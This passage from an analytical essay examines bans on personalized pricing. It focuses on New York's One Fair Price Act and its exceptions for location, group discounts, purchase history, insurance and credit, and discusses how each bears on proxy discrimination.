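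Supporters of the bans have mostly cited privacy and the cost of living. Smalley quotes a campaigner who says shoppers find it offensive for sellers to size them up, and the city council pointed to a claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. There is little public evidence of how common such pricing is. In October, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices.

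A complete ban on personal data would deal with proxies more thoroughly than fairness through unawareness does, because it removes the permitted characteristics X from the price along with the protected attribute D. The company that sells a download would have to charge everyone £12.50, which leaves both the minority and the majority better off than if only group membership were banned. But a single price can shut out the people it should protect, as in Cohen and colleagues' example.

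### Location, discounts and the exempt industries

The bans have exceptions. New York State's bill, the One Fair Price Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025), defines personal data broadly, as anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or device. But if a customer knowingly provides a location, a seller may use it to calculate the cost of a trip or delivery, or "to assess local supply and demand conditions".

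The 2025 disclosure law had a narrower exception, for ride-hailing fares based on distance and time, while the new wording isn't limited to transport. The Princeton Review defended its zip code prices by saying they reflected the cost of local tutors and local competition, which sounds very much like local supply and demand. The company with the download could make the same claim about its city customers, keep its prices of £20 and £10, and go on overcharging the minority. Courts might read the exception more strictly. A seller that guessed a customer's location from a phone or browser could not use the exception, because the customer would not have knowingly provided the location. This requirement would probably rule out the exception for the hotel websites in Smalley's report, which showed higher prices for the same New York rooms to people browsing from San Francisco.

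A ban on personal data would also allow surge pricing based on conditions in an area rather than on the rider, even where drivers' prejudice causes the shortage. A chain could likewise charge more in one branch than in another. Every customer in a branch pays the same shelf price, so the chain uses no personal data, but its prices can still be closely related to the racial make-up of the district.

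The bill also lets sellers give discounts to broad groups such as veterans, teachers and seniors, provided that customers identify themselves and the seller does not infer membership from other data. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) advises firms that such programmes should remain lawful. A discount for seniors uses age directly, which fairness through unawareness forbids wherever age is a protected attribute. Most American veterans are men, so a veterans' discount also lowers the average price men pay. The bill thus lets sellers openly use one protected attribute and an obvious correlate of another, while banning the hidden inferences that make up most proxy discrimination.

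Sellers may also base discounts on a customer's past purchases from them, so long as they disclose this and don't combine the records with other data. Purchase history contains many proxies for protected attributes, as the Business Council's examples of vitamins and infant formula show. The bill limits the harm by requiring sellers to offer the discount to everyone who meets published conditions, and to take it off a price they have openly charged for a reasonable time. A shop therefore could not raise its list price for a day and then give the increase back as a discount to the customers least willing to pay it.

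The One Fair Price Act does not cover insurance. It also exempts credit, including any price that depends even partly on an evaluation of creditworthiness. It would therefore not stop a lender from using personal data to add a markup for borrowers who seem unlikely to shop around, the practice that Bartlett and colleagues suspect is behind the mortgage gap.
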